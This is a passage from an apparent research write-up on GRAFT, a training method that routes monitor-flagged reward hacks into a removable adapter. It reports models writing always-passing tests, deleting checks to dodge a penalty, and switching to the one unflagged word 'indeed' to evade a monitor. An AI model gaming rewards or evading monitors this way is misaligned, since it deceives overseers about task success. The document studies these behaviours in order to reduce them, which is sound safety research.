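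With a reward penalty, the model stopped writing tests that always pass but deleted the check in about 26% of answers. A developer relying on the monitor might have concluded that the model no longer hacked. With GRAFT, the full model wrote tests that always pass in up to 38% of answers during training. After the developers deleted the forget adapter, the total hacking rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. The share of puzzles solved honestly in a version without loopholes rose from 60.2% to 79.2%.

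This result depended on routing. When the researchers updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model solved puzzles equally well but hacked in about 22% of answers. But in a variant where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, GRAFT did no better than inoculation prompting, which adds a request to cheat during training and removes it afterward.

The researchers also trained a model with 135 million weights in six simpler environments. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to an answer, and the monitor flagged every such word except "indeed". When flagged words were penalized, the model consistently used "indeed". On average across the six environments, penalties and filtering both left high rates of undetected hacks, while GRAFT left the fewest hacks of any method. In these tests, though, a fifth of the training answers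 came from anchor steps that penalized flagged hacks, so the monitor did influence the reward.

These experiments support diverting flagged answers over dropping or penalizing them. They don't show that diversion works better than projecting out the exploit's gradient, because the comparison did not include projection.

### Did absorption remove the undetected hacks?

In the number puzzles, undetected hacks never became common during training, so absorption had little to prevent. The researchers suggest that the model already earned full reward with tests that always passed, so other hacks offered little advantage. This explanation doesn't apply to the simpler environments where undetected hacks appeared throughout training.

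The forget adapter may also make undetected hacks more likely before the retain adapter learns them, so the retain adapter learns less from those hacks. Preventative steering relies on a similar effect. A supervised experiment suggests this effect isn't the whole explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts of a coding agent, half of which contained hacks, and labeled only a fifth of the hacks. GRAFT did better than a version that trained the forget adapter first and then froze it.

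When instructed to cheat in the test prompt, the model trained with GRAFT cheated in none of 99 tasks. A model trained with all hacks filtered out cheated in about 30%, and one trained with GRAFT without routing cheated in about 80%. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods cheated too rarely for the comparison to be very informative. The researchers trained only one model per method.

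Evidence for absorption of reward hacks is weak. Gradient sizes differed clearly between the adapters for Spanish and English, but not in the simpler environments. The adapter's design may also matter, since two LoRA adapters localized behavior less well than added neurons. If two adapters were unrestricted matrices added to the same weights, every unlabeled answer would give both the same gradient, so neither could absorb more than the other. Low-rank adapters probably have a milder version of this problem.

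### Useful skill in the removed part

Honest answers update both the forget adapter and the retain adapter, so deleting the forget adapter can remove part of the intended skill. The anchor environment is supposed to correct this by training the retain adapter to work alone. Without anchor updates, task performance in the simpler environments fell almost to zero in two cases and below the starting model's level in a third case. In the number puzzles, however, leaving out anchor updates made no significant difference.

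The loss can also appear on other tasks. When the researchers tested the puzzle-trained model on programming prompts that differed more from its training, deleting the forget adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 points in four of five variants. The full model had hacked about as rarely as the starting model in those variants, so the deletion removed almost no hacking.

GRAFT also needs the full model to keep producing honest answers. In a version of a sorting task that rewarded cheating on half of the prompts, the model couldn't tell which prompts those were, so it tried to cheat on all of them and never learned to sort. A penalty worked slightly better there because it made honest answers more worthwhile. Diversion also lets the full model cheat during training, which could be dangerous if it has access to outside systems.

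### Labels, and a way to do without them

Routing still needs a monitor that catches some of the hacks, though it doesn't have to catch them all. In the simpler environments, models trained with GRAFT hacked less than models trained with a penalty even when the monitor caught only 10% of the hacks it could recognize, though they often did worse on the task. But the detected hacks have to be similar enough to the undetected ones. In an arithmetic task, swapping which words the monitor flagged raised the hacking rate under GRAFT to about 60%. If the monitor misses a new exploit completely, routing has no flagged examples of it to use. Steering vectors have so far been too imprecise to replace the monitor.

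A proposal on an AI safety forum combines diversion with projection so that developers wouldn't have to label individual answers. The developer first identifies activation directions associated with reward hacking or a bad persona. During reinforcement learning, the part of each update perpendicular to those directions goes into the main weights, and the rest goes into a removable adapter. If the adapter's size suddenly increased, the developer could trace the increase to particular environments, fix them and restart training. Otherwise, the developer would discard the adapter after training. The proposal has not been tested in reinforcement learning.

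In its simplest form, it probably wouldn't work. Let the columns of $Q$ be the chosen directions and $\Delta W$ the total change to a weight matrix. If $Q$ stays fixed and the trainer uses plain gradient descent, the adapter ends up containing $QQ^\top \Delta W$. Discarding it leaves

$$W_0 + (I - QQ^\top)\,\Delta W$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix. Training normally and subtracting the unwanted component afterward would give exactly the same weights. When Nadaf tried that subtraction on misaligned models, as described earlier, it did not selectively reduce their misalignment.

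A better version might update the adapter more strongly than the main weights, so that the adapter learns the hack first and leaves the main weights less to learn. GRAFT's doubled updates have a similar effect, but it applies them to answers a monitor has flagged. Without labels, the stronger updates would also move useful skill into the adapter whenever that skill uses the same directions.
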